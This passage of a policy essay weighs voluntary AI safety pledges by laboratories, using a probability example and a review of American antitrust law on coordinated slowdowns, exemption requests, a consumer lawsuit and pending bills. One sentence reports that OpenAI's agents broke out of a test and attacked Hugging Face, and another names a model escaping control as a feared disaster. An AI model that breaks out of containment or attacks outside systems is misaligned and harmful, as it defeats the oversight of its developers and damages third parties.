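The formula also assumes that harm grows with the amount sold. If a pledge covers 90 percent of the invented crop of 1,000 tonnes, buyers outside it can take only 100 tonnes, the harvest of about 33 hectares, so the damage they cause in a year cannot exceed that area. But a single developer might be enough to cause the disasters that worry AI researchers, such as an engineered epidemic or a model that escapes control.

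Suppose there are ten developers. Nine are fairly careful, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The tenth is careless and has a 10 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.90 ≈ 18 percent.

If the nine careful developers sign a pledge that removes their risk entirely, the yearly chance of a disaster falls to 10 percent. Signing up 90 percent of the developers therefore removes less than half of the risk, and the chance of a disaster over ten years is still 65 percent if nothing else changes. The remaining risk is this high partly because the careless developer in this example is the one that refuses to sign, which seems likely when signing is voluntary.

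A pledge that covers only some laboratories does more good when it concerns their own accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Better controls at OpenAI could prevent another such attack whether or not anyone in China adopts them, and they would not make a Chinese laboratory more dangerous. When a soy trader turns away a farmer, by contrast, the farmer looks for another buyer. The accord and the evaluator pledges mostly concern controls against a laboratory's own accidents, so they can do some good without covering every laboratory. Laboratories that haven't signed could much more easily undermine a pledge to withhold a capability or slow down.

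Many everyday harms from AI, such as fraud or fake intimate images, also grow with use. A pledge by the most popular services can reduce these harms roughly in proportion to their share of users, as long as those users don't move elsewhere.

### Whether competition law allows an agreement

Amodei's second step was for laboratories in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits. They might agree to stop training a model that can break into computer systems until it has passed certain safety tests. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of competition law.

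Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. If the agreement served no other purpose, the court would treat it as illegal without examining its effects, and a safety motive would be unlikely to change that.

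In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the defence. AI laboratories could answer that they would be setting a safety standard, while the engineers were suppressing price competition, but no court has ruled on that argument for AI.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. The table draws on Holland & Knight and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

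| Conduct | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| One laboratory admits evaluators or slows down by itself | Little risk, because there is no agreement with a competitor |
| Laboratories share technical information about threats | Probably lawful if they leave out prices, output and plans |
| Laboratories fund safety research together but set their own timetables | Probably judged by the rule of reason |
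| Laboratories agree to slow down or limit the computing power used in training | High risk, and possibly illegal whatever the motive |

There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines in December 2024. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed a market-share threshold of 25 percent for research collaborations. An agreement among the five leading laboratories would almost certainly exceed that, and one small enough to qualify would leave out most of the frontier.

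According to a 2014 policy statement, companies can usually share technical information about cybersecurity threats. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the Justice Department was considering an update for AI. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the department's antitrust work, said in September that any frontier laboratory could have a meeting but that none had asked for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

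Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the other federal competition authority, and suspects that the companies want protection from new rivals. A shared standard could have that effect, since a $50 million test matters little to Google but might put a start-up out of business. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. But competition officials from both parties have said that existing law leaves room for genuine cooperation on safety.

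OpenAI takes a similar view of its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three did not need a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Lehane's statement need not contradict Amodei's, because the talks appear to concern safety measures, while Amodei was writing about limits on development.

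Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies reached an agreement, and public support for the same idea may not be enough. Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release dates with rivals.

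In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of competition specialists. Their most common view was that companies need guidance but no new exemption. One contributor, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the law lets authorities weigh safety against lost competition. Brazil's CADE left the same question open when it closed the soy case without ruling on the pact.

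Congress has considered a narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a report that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the end of November. As described, the proposal would protect warnings between laboratories but not an agreement to slow down.

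A law that set the limits would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. It could also cover Amazon, Microsoft and later entrants without their signatures. Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, is reworking another bill to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. An American law could restrict foreign models sold in the United States, but it could not stop a developer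 in China from training and publishing one.
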